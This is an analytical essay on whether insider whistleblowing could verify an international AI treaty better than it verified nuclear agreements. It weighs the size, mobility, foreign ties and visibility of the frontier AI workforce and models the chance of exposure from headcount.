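# Would insiders expose violations of an AI treaty more readily than violations of a nuclear one?

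## The claim and the terms it rests on

Societal verification is the detection of treaty violations through reports by citizens, scientists and employees rather than by inspectors, sensors and satellites. The idea comes from nuclear disarmament, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) governance would apply parts of it to agreements on the most capable AI systems. Suppose a state has promised not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation, then trains one in secret. Engineers set up the run, technicians keep the machines working, a supplier delivered the chips and an official approved the money. The question is which of them would know that the work broke a treaty, and whether any of them would report it.

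An insider is anyone whose work gives them direct knowledge of the activity, including contractors, suppliers and data centre staff. A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reports a violation to an authority, a treaty body or the public. Exposure is the moment when a party able to act on the violation learns of it from credible evidence, whether or not the public does. A covert project is AI development that one party to an agreement hides from the others. A foreign intelligence service may know of such a project for years before any newspaper does, and the earlier date is what matters for a treaty.

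### Where the idea comes from

According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023), the Manhattan Project physicist Leo Szilard proposed as early as 1946 that civil society help check arms agreements. Disarmament studies in the 1950s turned the proposal into draft law. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wrote a revision of the UN Charter that would have required anyone with information about a violation to report it at once to a UN inspection service. It offered informants rewards and asylum, and barred states from penalising them. Lewis Bohn, who had written on the subject for the RAND Corporation in 1956, wanted governments to make it a crime to hide a violation from the control agency. Szilard later suggested a tax-free award of a million dollars, payable by the accused government. American worries about spying, and later the use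 of satellites and surveillance aircraft under national control, pushed these proposals aside.

Joseph Rotblat revived the idea at the end of the Cold War. He too had worked on the Manhattan Project, and he co-founded the Pugwash movement, in which scientists work for disarmament. He introduced the term "societal verification" in 1992 and made his fullest case for it a year later. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat 1993) defines the term broadly, as all monitoring of a treaty by non-technological means.

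For most weapons, he wrote, verification that works 90 to 95 per cent of the time is generally good enough. It would not be enough in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, because a state that kept even a few warheads could blackmail the others. Instruments alone were unlikely to bring the error close enough to zero, so the treaty would also have to rely on people. The treaty, and then each country's own law, would give citizens both a right and a duty to report violations, so that telling an international body about a secret arsenal would no longer be treason. Scientists would monitor more systematically, keeping a register of specialists and noting who changed jobs, who stopped publishing, and which institutes hired more young engineers than their declared work could explain.

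Rotblat thought insider reporting was especially well suited to nuclear weapons. He argued that a hidden arsenal or secret production line requires many people with specialised skills, and that people dread nuclear war enough to overcome the taboo on informing against their own country. His evidence for the second point was a 1958 opinion poll in six countries, in each of which at least half of the respondents said they would report an attempt to make nuclear weapons secretly. Overall, the figure was 84 per cent among scientists and engineers and 69 per cent among everyone else. This evidence is thin, because scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 per cent of the samples, all six countries were democracies, and respondents risked nothing by saying yes to a pollster.

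He saw the difficulty with dictatorships and used Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his test case. If Iraq refused to join the treaty, other states would treat the refusal as a declaration of intent. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its soil, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. The weak step in this argument is that an Iraqi engineer, before reporting, would have to believe that a government cheating on the treaty would still honour the clause protecting informants.

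Al-Sayed and colleagues record that negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the only nuclear disarmament treaty so far, considered a "Rotblat clause" on citizens' reporting of violations but did not agree to it. The nuclear side of the comparison therefore shows only what insiders did without such a clause, usually at their own risk. Nobody can say how a working system of citizens' reporting would have performed.

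### What inspectors can check, and what they cannot

Nuclear verification relies mainly on tracking materials that are hard to make and easy to trace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons do not build them, tracks uranium and plutonium. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, it does so because weapon-usable material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, and because both elements are relatively rare and emit radiation. States declare what they hold and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, weigh and measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the building with its floor plan. The Agency aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared site. The United States and the Soviet Union checked limits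 on each other's missiles by satellite and, under later treaties, by inspection as well. A network of about 300 sensor stations monitors for nuclear tests.

Human sources have played a smaller and mostly informal part. In Baker's account, whistleblowers, spies, indiscreet accomplices and voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies help inspectors find sites that a state has not declared. Until the early 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly built a weapon despite the inspections. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors go almost anywhere in a state and interview people who work in its nuclear programme. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, though it has faced few known attempts to cheat.

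Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, concentrate on two ways to violate an AI agreement: unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. A training run is the computation that produces a model. Its size is often given in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also prohibit some kinds of research.

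Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify because it is physical, countable and concentrated; one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. But an outsider can know where the chips are without knowing what they compute. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives this as the reason satellites and espionage cannot reliably verify AI rules by themselves. It adds that a government can credibly account for what a known team does but may find it very hard to show that no other team exists.

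AI research leaves even less physical evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges it harder to detect than its historical analogues, because chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. Societal verification relies on insiders, who matter most when physical evidence is weakest, but those cases often have the fewest insiders. A hidden data centre involves builders, electricians and suppliers, while work on a prohibited algorithm may involve only a small research team.

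### Three layers that depend on people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper whose lead author also wrote the nuclear study above, gives the most detailed treatment of the human side. It describes six "layers" of verification, each able in principle to establish compliance on its own, for AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Three of the layers use hardware in or around the chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which the paper groups as personnel-based verification because they all rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group of people silent.

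A whistleblower programme in their sense is a formal scheme to which the inspected state agrees. Employees meet the verifiers regularly and in person, so that an employer cannot quietly cut them off. They may also see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, and can then recognise a false statement. Anonymous reporting, money and professional norms supply the encouragement. (Rotblat would have disregarded anonymous reports altogether, for fear of hoaxes, and he doubted that rewards were wise.)

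Interviews are meant to uncover what people do not intend to reveal. Colleagues who have agreed on a false story must all tell it convincingly, and some may struggle. More reliable lie detection would make interviews more effective, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

Intelligence agencies do not need the suspected state's consent. They gather human intelligence from recruited agents and defectors, and they also intercept communications and break into computers. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than by its own efforts. This intelligence work overlaps only partly with the citizen reporting Rotblat had in mind. Both can expose violations, but recruited agents break the law, whereas Rotblat's citizens would be protected by it.

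Baker and colleagues conclude that personnel-based verification "offers simplicity, but its reliability is unclear". There is little dispute about its simplicity. None of the three methods depends on new hardware, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible in less than a year. That rating concerns how soon a programme could start. Whether insiders would come forward depends, according to Baker and colleagues, on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and a violator could restrict the work to a few well-vetted people under surveillance. Their assessment draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and no one has yet tried such a programme on an AI treaty.

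Precedents from domestic law help less than they seem to. Wasil and colleagues cite the American securities regulator, which paid 83 million dollars to three whistleblowers who revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. In that case the state rewarded people for informing on a company, whereas the offender under a treaty may be the state itself, which controls the police and courts.

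The human layers do not depend entirely on the courage of people in the AI laboratory, because each attempt to cheat the technical checks also involves other people, who are possible witnesses. Somebody has to alter the chip design or tamper with the sensor, and a state that hid a data centre under water to escape satellites might have to hire one of the few firms that know how to build one.

### Four premises and four objections

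None of the works above fully states the claim that insider reporting could work better for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. The claim combines Rotblat's account of how scientists notice one another with the recent AI proposals. It rests on four premises about the frontier AI workforce, meaning the people able to design and run the training of the most capable models. These people are supposed to be few, to change employers often, to have colleagues in other countries, and to be publicly known.

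Public visibility has the clearest support in the AI literature. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* has intelligence agencies start their search for covert projects with the individuals and organisations likely to do restricted work, which assumes that someone can list them. Developers make this easier by naming contributors in the papers that accompany their models. The argument for mobility and foreign contacts is still largely Rotblat's. He thought that changes of employer should be recorded as clues, and that scientists, as members of an international profession, would wonder where a colleague had gone. Applied to AI, the argument would be that people who leave a laboratory take their knowledge beyond its control, and that those with friends abroad have someone to tell. The 2025 draft treaty adds that people inside a secret project may fear what they are building, which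 would give them a motive to expose it. Rotblat said much the same about nuclear war, so fear alone does not distinguish the AI case from the nuclear one.

Unlike the other premises, the premise that the workforce is small also counts against the claim. Rotblat expected nuclear cheating to surface because it needed many specialists, and Baker and colleagues likewise rely on the large number of people in AI development, typically hundreds. A small workforce is easier for outside observers to track, but it includes fewer people who might speak out. Wasil and colleagues accordingly name "minimizing organisation size" among the ways to defeat whistleblowing. The claim therefore holds only if the gain from easier tracking exceeds the loss from having fewer potential whistleblowers.

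Four objections concern conditions that the premises assume. One is that a government could move the work into a state-run laboratory, where staff would be vetted and watched, might be unable to resign freely, and would no longer be named on papers. AI researchers are easy to track today mostly because of commercial and academic habits that a state can end by order.

Chinese secrecy law raises the same problem that Rotblat encountered in Iraq. Most agreements worth having would need China as a party. If Chinese law treats the facts of a violation as a state secret, anyone who reports them commits a crime at home, whatever protections the treaty contains.

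The third difficulty is compartmentalisation, the division of work so that each person learns only what their task requires. A technician who replaces failed chips sees the same racks in a lawful training run as in an unlawful one, and an engineer who cleans data need not know how large the model will be. Hundreds of people may therefore work on a violation that only a dozen know to be one. Letting employees see their employer's declarations would partly help, because the technician could compare the declared number of chips with the number in the hall. But a state running an undeclared site would be very unlikely to let its staff make that comparison.

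The last objection is automation. If AI systems take over the engineering, fewer people need to know about a violation, and Baker and colleagues accept that this would weaken every method that depends on people. They still expect some people to be involved, including the heads of the organisation, those who build and maintain the data centres, and those who oversee the systems in use. They also suggest the possibility of training automated engineers to refuse illegal work and report it. A violator could remove or omit that training, but whoever did so would be another person who knew something they could report.

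## How small, mobile and visible the frontier AI workforce is

One way to test the premise that few people can build frontier AI systems is to count the contributors whom developers often name for each model. The counts vary widely, from fewer than 200 for one model to more than 1,250 for another. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors to three models that OpenAI, Meta and Google released in 2023 and 2024, so their figures are already dated. For later years, the best-studied developer is the Chinese company DeepSeek. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the 223 people named on its first five papers. The same researchers' Hoover Institution essay, *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (June 2026), extends the work to seven papers.

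| Model or papers | Published | People named | Narrower group | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 287 | 85 core contributors | Baker and colleagues |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 2023–24 | 1,254 | 712 core contributors | Baker and colleagues |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | 529 | 222 core contributors | Baker and colleagues |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 2024 | 265 | – | Zegart and Johnston |
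| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024–25 | 197 | 148 in research and engineering | Zegart and Johnston |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 194 | 18 core contributors | Zegart and Johnston |
| Seven DeepSeek papers | 2024–26 | 356 | 31 named on all seven | Hoover Institution |

These figures measure different things because each company decides whom to name and whom to call a core contributor. Core contributors make up 9 per cent of the names listed for R1, 30 per cent for GPT-4 and 57 per cent for Gemini, but Google's project is unlikely to have needed a share of essential people six times as large as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek also names data annotators and compliance staff as authors. Its first paper listed 53 people in annotation, compliance, business and design separately from its 86 authors, and 40 of those 53 became authors of later papers. A longer list may therefore mean only that the company credits more kinds of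 work.

For a treaty, the people missing from the lists matter as much as those on them. The counts by Baker and colleagues exclude outside collaborators. In its paper, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing the infrastructure behind GPT-4, apparently without naming the engineers. The lists probably also omit the people who build and maintain data centres, suppliers' staff, and the developers' own product staff. Some of these people would make good witnesses. A cloud engineer, for example, may know how many chips a training run used and for how many weeks. A verifier would need this information to check compliance with a limit on computation.

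### Who can lead a training run, and who can see one

One estimate from inside the industry is much lower than most of these lists suggest. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an interview for The Verge, Heath (2025) asked David Luan how many people in the world could plan and carry out the entire training of a frontier model. Luan ran Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab and had earlier led research at OpenAI. He said he would trust "probably sub-150" people with "a giant dollar amount of compute". He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a team that already had enough of those 150, and that the total was probably below 1,000.

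Luan was answering off the cuff. He also recruits such people, and had just defended their enormous pay on the ground that there were so few of them. Google's contributor list for Gemini alone is longer than his total for the whole world, but his estimate is compatible with such lists if most of the people on them do work that others could learn to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* counts more generously, and its figures depend heavily on the definition. Technical staff at the frontier companies number in the thousands, but the count reaches tens of millions if it includes every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. The paper treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure for the people relevant to frontier development.

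A foreign intelligence service could keep track of 1,000 people, and would probably notice if twenty of the leading 150 dropped out of public life in the same year. Tracking tens of thousands is closer to population surveillance. The short list would also go out of date. Luan pointed out that some of the best people in the field had entered it only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance become useful very quickly with guidance from a few experienced colleagues. A patient government could build most of a team from people whom no foreign service had thought to watch, with only a handful of veterans to teach them.

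Luan's description of the work also suggests that a covert training run would be hard to compartmentalise, because researchers would struggle to do their jobs without knowing something about their colleagues' work. In ordinary software, one engineer can write the save function while another handles cloud storage, and neither needs to understand the other's part. He said that training a model is different because all the work ends in a single product. Choices made early in training affect later fine-tuning and the speed of the finished model, sometimes unpredictably. Each researcher is therefore likely to know a good deal, which is encouraging for societal verification. But the same feature keeps teams small, so there may not be many people who could report a violation. Luan would rather have ten excellent people than a hundred average ones, and he recommends "tiny teams with lots of compute".

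None of this applies to the technicians, or to people who only use a new model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek encourages its employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their routine work and send back the results, which it turns into new training tasks. These users could testify that the model exists and what it can do, but they could say little about how much computation went into it. A covert project could cut them off, though this would make the model somewhat worse.

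### Movement between employers

Luan's own career fits the premise that frontier researchers change jobs often. He was at OpenAI from 2017 to mid-2020, led Google's work on large language models, then co-founded the start-up Adept, and in 2024 moved to Amazon with most of Adept's technical team. Heath calls this last move a "reverse acquihire", in which a large company hires a start-up's founders and core staff and pays a licensing fee, but does not buy the start-up, which has to carry on without them. He mentions similar deals between Google and Windsurf and between Meta and Scale AI.

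Such moves carry knowledge of one company's methods into another. They are less useful for exposing a violation than the departure of a single disaffected employee, because someone who moves with their whole team still works beside the people a report would incriminate. The examples also don't establish a turnover rate, because they concern the most sought-after people in one country at a time when companies were competing fiercely for them. An ordinary infrastructure engineer may stay at one company for much longer.

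DeepSeek's central team looks more settled. Zegart and Johnston found 31 people who contributed to all five papers they studied, and the 2026 update found 31 who contributed to all seven. Anyone who contributed to all seven also contributed to the first five, so if both counts used the same rules, these are the same 31 people and the group lost no contributors in more than a year. However, the update used a stricter rule for including authors, which may have changed the count.

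Being listed as an author does not prove that someone still works at the organisation either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists former staff as authors and marks their names to show they have left. Some of the 31 may have left before the paper appeared. Even so, a team this stable would produce few former employees, who are usually easier for an outsider to approach than people who still depend on the organisation for their salary.

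### Ties between the United States and China

The best evidence on researchers' movement between China and the United States comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It started from an earlier random sample of 175 of the 1,428 papers at NeurIPS 2019, one of the most selective AI conferences. Of the papers' 675 authors, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang traced all 100 in 2025 and found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities, and three in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

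The sample covers people who published at an academic conference, so it represents the staff of frontier companies only roughly. It also sorts institutions by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher in an American company's Beijing office would count as having stayed. With those reservations, the figures show that many people in American AI have old classmates, and often family, in China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute estimate that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. If the United States ran a covert project with its present workforce, many of the staff would know someone in China.

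People who know someone abroad would not necessarily tell them about a violation. Sheehan and Zhuang describe years of pressure on these people. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Several engineers also said that customs officers had searched their devices or those of friends and colleagues. Someone who already expects to be suspected of spying has good reason to avoid any conversation that might look like it. Permanent moves are also infrequent, with ten departures from a group of 100 in six years, or fewer than two a year. Those who do move can still matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, one of the country's leading model developers.

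The ties look weaker from the Chinese side. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications, to trace where DeepSeek's authors had studied and worked. Of the 201 people for whom they had affiliation records, 111 (55 per cent) had never had an affiliation outside China. Forty-nine had at some point had one in the United States, but for 31 of them it lasted only a year. The 2026 update covered the longer author list and found almost the same share with no affiliation outside China, 145 of 271 (53.5 per cent). Among authors who had moved between countries, 70 per cent ended up in China.

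These percentages are uncertain because OpenAlex can confuse people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston's list of current American employers includes Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. One of their examples of a researcher with long American experience appears only as "B. Zhang". Such errors add foreign affiliations that the real author never had, so the true share of authors who never left China may be higher than 53.5 per cent. It could also be lower, because OpenAlex takes affiliations from publications, and a student who took a master's degree in London without publishing would appear never to have left. It is not clear which error is larger, but only a very large one would overturn the finding that DeepSeek recruits much of its staff from people trained entirely in China.

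The 31 people who have contributed most continuously to DeepSeek's papers are more international than the rest. Ten of them, about a third, have only Chinese affiliations on record, compared with more than half of all authors whose affiliations are known. Up to 21 of the people who would know most about a DeepSeek training run may therefore once have had colleagues abroad. They may no longer be able to talk to those colleagues freely, since China has limited travel by some AI researchers.

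Future researchers will probably have fewer such ties. In 2019, 56 per cent of the sampled NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree were at American institutions and 37 per cent at Chinese ones. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of all sampled authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent. The 2022 study gave no new figure for how many Chinese graduates stayed in China, but it noted that more were doing so. One reason, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, is that researchers no longer have to leave China to work on frontier models.

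### How much an outsider can see

Sheehan and Zhuang's study is good evidence that the AI workforce is visible. They used public sources such as LinkedIn profiles and personal websites to find all 100 researchers they studied six years later. An intelligence service with more staff, and access to travel and phone records, could presumably do this every month for a much larger group.

Author lists help in China as well. DeepSeek's practice of marking departed staff comes close to the register of scientists' job changes that Rotblat wanted, except that the company publishes it voluntarily and could stop at any time. Identifying the people named is harder. Zegart and Johnston had affiliations for 201 of 223 authors, or 90 per cent, and the 2026 update had them for 271 of 356, or 76 per cent. Foreign observers who rely on publication records would therefore know little more than the names of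 85 people on DeepSeek's lists. Chinese authorities, from whom a Chinese whistleblower would need to hide, would have no such difficulty.

Laboratories have commercial reasons to disclose less, and a decline in publication would weaken this premise everywhere. Google still credits people on at least some models. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) names more than 80 contributors with surnames from A to H alone, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. But Gemma 4, like DeepSeek's models, is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. A company gains more from explaining how a model works if it gives the model away than if it sells access to a closed one, and closed models are often the ones that would matter most for a treaty. OpenAI listed 287 names for GPT-4 and 265 for o1, which shows no sharp fall up to the end of 2024, but these lists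 don't cover its practice since.

Visibility can also make an anonymous whistleblower easier to identify. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that commercial AI models, given one unsigned text at a time, named the reviewer for about half of some 15,000 anonymous reviews written for ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the models could not have memorised them. Authors already familiar to the model were easier to identify, and having an AI rewrite the text only partly protected the writer.

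Many of the people who review for ICML also build frontier models, so this test closely matches the frontier AI workforce. An employer looking for a leaker would also have fewer suspects to consider than the models did. But a two-line tip provides much less text to analyze than a conference review, and a conversation leaves none. The risk of being identified from their writing weakens the case for anonymous written reports, at least from researchers who have published widely, and strengthens the case for the regular in-person meetings that Baker and colleagues propose.

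### Which premises hold, and for whom

Commercial AI in the United States fits the claim fairly well. Few people can lead a training run, their careers are easy to follow, and many have connections in China. The evidence that they often change employers is plausible but anecdotal. In China, the DeepSeek studies partly support the claim that the workforce is visible, since the authors' names are public but about a quarter have no known affiliation. The studies offer little evidence of mobility, and most of the traceable authors have no recorded working ties abroad.

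All these figures describe people who work in the open, and a government would not choose the staff of a covert project at random. It would prefer people with no foreign connections and short publication records. China could find plenty of them. DeepSeek alone has 145 authors with purely Chinese records, well above the 85 core contributors OpenAI named for GPT-4, although some of the 145 may be annotators or compliance staff. But China would have to leave out some of its best people. The 80 DeepSeek authors with any American affiliation are the most cited group in the company, averaging 4,108 citations, although mistaken identities may inflate that number. An American project that excluded everyone with a Chinese degree would also lose much of its talent, if the Paulson Institute's 38 per cent is anywhere near right.

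Foreign ties are probably the weakest of the four premises in the longer term, because each new group of Chinese researchers has less reason to go abroad. The workforce is highly visible today but could easily be hidden, and automation would shrink its already small numbers.

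## How the chance of exposure depends on headcount

A smaller workforce makes it less likely that somebody talks, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. An insider exposes a covert project only if they know of the activity, recognise it as a violation and report it, and somebody able to act believes the report. Multiplying the chances of these four steps gives the disclosure rate, p, the yearly probability that one insider causes exposure.

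The number of people involved depends on the violation. If a developer makes a false declaration about a model, Baker and colleagues expect the researchers who worked on it to know, along with the officials who ordered the deception and the engineers who fooled any monitoring devices. A hidden data centre would involve many more people, including staff in finance, procurement and legal departments. Many of these extra people would not recognise the violation. A procurement clerk who pays for transformers, for example, has no reason to think that the building they are for has not been declared.

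Suppose, for illustration, that everyone on a project knows of the work, one in ten recognises it as a violation, 2 per cent of those report it in a given year, and half of the reports convince someone. Then p, the chance that a given person exposes the violation that year, is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5, or one in a thousand. Doubling any of these three chances doubles p, so a treaty body would gain as much from confirming twice as many of the true reports it receives as from persuading twice as many people to come forward.

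Suppose each insider has a probability p of exposing the violation in any given year. If N insiders decide independently, the probability that all of them stay silent for T years is (1 − p)^(NT), which is close to exp(−pNT) when p is small. The chance of exposure is therefore about 1 − exp(−pNT). While that chance is small, it is almost proportional to headcount. Automation might allow a tenfold cut in staff, which would make exposure about ten times less likely if the people who remain are no likelier to talk. They would have to be about ten times likelier to talk to offset the cut.

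### Where the usual value of p comes from

The best-known estimate of p comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes 2016, PLoS ONE). Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would need so many accomplices that it would soon come to light. He estimated p from three real secrets. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis and withheld treatment from them. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI, which the agency's own scientist Frederic Whitehurst exposed.

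| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and calculated p from that. He deliberately chose high headcounts. For PRISM he used 30,000, the entire staff of the NSA, though he acknowledged that far fewer people probably knew about it. High headcounts lower p, which makes secrets look easier to keep and so strengthens his case against conspiracy theories. He then used the lowest of the three values, about 4 in a million. He designed this figure to be a minimum, so it is a poor central estimate for a treaty.

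The paper also contained a mathematical mistake. Grimes modelled some groups that shrink as members die, but his formula treated the number of people left at the end as though it had been the number all along. On his graphs, the total chance that a secret had already come out rose for some years and then fell, which is impossible. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out three days after publication in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Just over a month later, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. The results for groups of constant size did not change, and neither did p. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the corrected formula to a growing group but kept the 2016 value of p, so it adds no evidence about how often people talk.

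The data are a more serious problem than the formula. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that three cases are too few, that the headcounts are guesswork, and that the sample leaves out every secret that was kept. He thought that hundreds of people, or even just tens, might have known about PRISM. He accepted that very large conspiracies are hard to hide, but said everyone knew this already.

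Grimes's figures also don't show that larger groups lose their secrets sooner. The FBI laboratory and the NSA both kept theirs for six years, although he assumed sixty times as many people at the NSA. The Tuskegee study, with more than thirteen times the laboratory's headcount, stayed secret four times as long. Three cases can't disprove the formula's assumption that each additional person adds risk, which is plausible on other grounds, but they don't demonstrate it either.

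Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, disputes another assumption, that any leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, the AT&T technician Mark Klein alleged that AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. The press reported some of this, but the programme continued, and the government prosecuted Drake. Snowden succeeded because he brought proof. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial to two national newspapers, with no result, and Peter Buxtun, who eventually exposed the study, had tried several times before. In each of these failed attempts, somebody recognised the wrong and reported it, but reporting it was not enough.

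A treaty partner would probably be a better audience for an insider's tip than a newspaper. A rival government has its own reasons to suspect cheating and can compare the tip with satellite images or intercepted messages, though it may also suspect that the informant is a plant. Even so, if the insider says where a hidden data centre is, others can check. An insider who can describe only what a model was trained to do may need documents, as Snowden did.

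Overcounting the people who knew makes Grimes's p too low, while studying only exposed secrets makes it too high. Grimes expected the true rate for most conspiracies to be well above his minimum, because even small ones such as Watergate came out quickly. Hagen replies that nobody can count the secrets that were kept. If, for every programme that was exposed, nine others of the same size had stayed secret for six years, the true rate would be roughly a tenth of the estimate. Hagen also dates the Tuskegee deception from 1932 rather than 1947, which makes it 40 years long and lowers that case's p to about 2.6 in a million. This correction matters much less than the uncertainty about headcounts.

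### What 300 people would have to do

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* At Grimes's lowest p, a project of that size would have a 79 per cent chance of exposure within three years. His own version of the formula, which caps the rate of exposure at one a year, gives 71 per cent. Both figures overstate the chance because they use the peak headcount for the whole period. If the staff had grown steadily from nothing to 129,000 over the three years, the 79 per cent would fall to 55 per cent.

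A covert AI project might have 300 people, close to the 287 whom OpenAI named for GPT-4. Over two years, the same p gives a chance of exposure of about 0.25 per cent. For a 50 per cent chance, p would have to be about 0.00116, which is about 280 times higher. A violator may also need to keep the secret for much less than two years. If six months is enough, p would have to be four times as high as that for a 50 per cent chance of exposure.

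The multiple of 280, which makes societal verification look hopeless, depends almost entirely on a guess about how many people knew about PRISM. If 30,000 did, the AI project has almost no chance of being exposed within two years. If 300 did, Grimes's method gives a p one hundred times higher, and the chance rises to 22 per cent. If only 30 did, it rises to 91 per cent. Calculations from these cases therefore cannot settle whether 300 people could keep an AI project secret.

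The required p may be easier to judge when broken back into steps. Suppose again that everyone knows of the work, one in ten recognises the violation and half of the reports convince someone. A p of 0.00116 then means that about 2.3 per cent of those who recognise the violation must report it each year. In a project of 300, 30 people would recognise it, and together they would have to make about seven reports per decade. That is a lot to expect of people who risk prison, but it is not absurd.

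A huge nuclear programme has fewer possible witnesses than its headcount suggests. A programme of 129,000 people is 430 times as large as an AI project of 300, but most workers on a construction site do not know what the plant is for. If only one in a hundred of the 129,000 understood the purpose, there would be 1,290 informed people. A training run may be harder to divide up, since researchers need to know about one another's work. If all 300 people on the AI project understood its purpose, the nuclear programme would have only about four times as many possible witnesses. Both shares are invented, but they show that the comparison should count the people who understand the purpose, a number that payrolls do not give.

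Frequent job changes and friends abroad could plausibly raise p, but no study has measured by how much. *Additional research for Plan A*, which lists open questions about a scenario for governing AI, reports that members of the team that modelled covert projects had different intuitions about such estimates and remain substantially uncertain.

### When insiders influence one another

The formula is for insiders who decide independently, but the same security office vets all of them, and they all hear what happened to the last person who talked. The FBI ran background checks on everyone in the Manhattan Project, according to AI Frontiers. Such shared pressures lower p for everyone. They also make insiders' decisions correlated, which reduces the chance of exposure even when the average p stays the same.

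At a p of 0.00116, a project of 300 people has a 50 per cent chance of exposure. If vetting and fear silence everyone in half of all such projects, and p is twice as high in the other half, the average p stays the same but the chance of exposure falls to 37.5 per cent. This is because some of the extra willingness to talk occurs in projects that would probably have been exposed anyway. For 129,000 people at Grimes's p, the same assumption lowers the chance from 79 to 48 per cent. Hiring more people could never raise it above 50 per cent, since nobody talks in half of the projects. Pressure that affects everyone in a project therefore reduces the chance of exposure more for large projects than for small ones. However, a small project can vet each person more thoroughly and watch them more closely, so its p may already be lower.

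Contact among doubters can make exposure more likely. An engineer who suspects a violation may say nothing because nobody else seems worried. If two engineers compare notes, both may become surer of what they have seen, and two reports that agree are easier to believe than one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts on insiders' own fear of the technology. An alarming test result could also make exposure more likely by frightening the whole staff in the same week. But security officers can plant informers among the staff to make people afraid to compare notes.

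With the regular meetings with verifiers that Baker and colleagues propose, employees would not need to find a coworker they can trust. The meetings would take place in a building the verifier controls and would all last equally long, so that an employer could not tell who had more to say. Paying whistleblowers could also help. The American securities regulator awarded them about 600 million dollars in 2023, with each award worth 10 to 30 per cent of the fines the tip had contributed to. Paying only for allegations that the verifier can confirm would discourage false ones.

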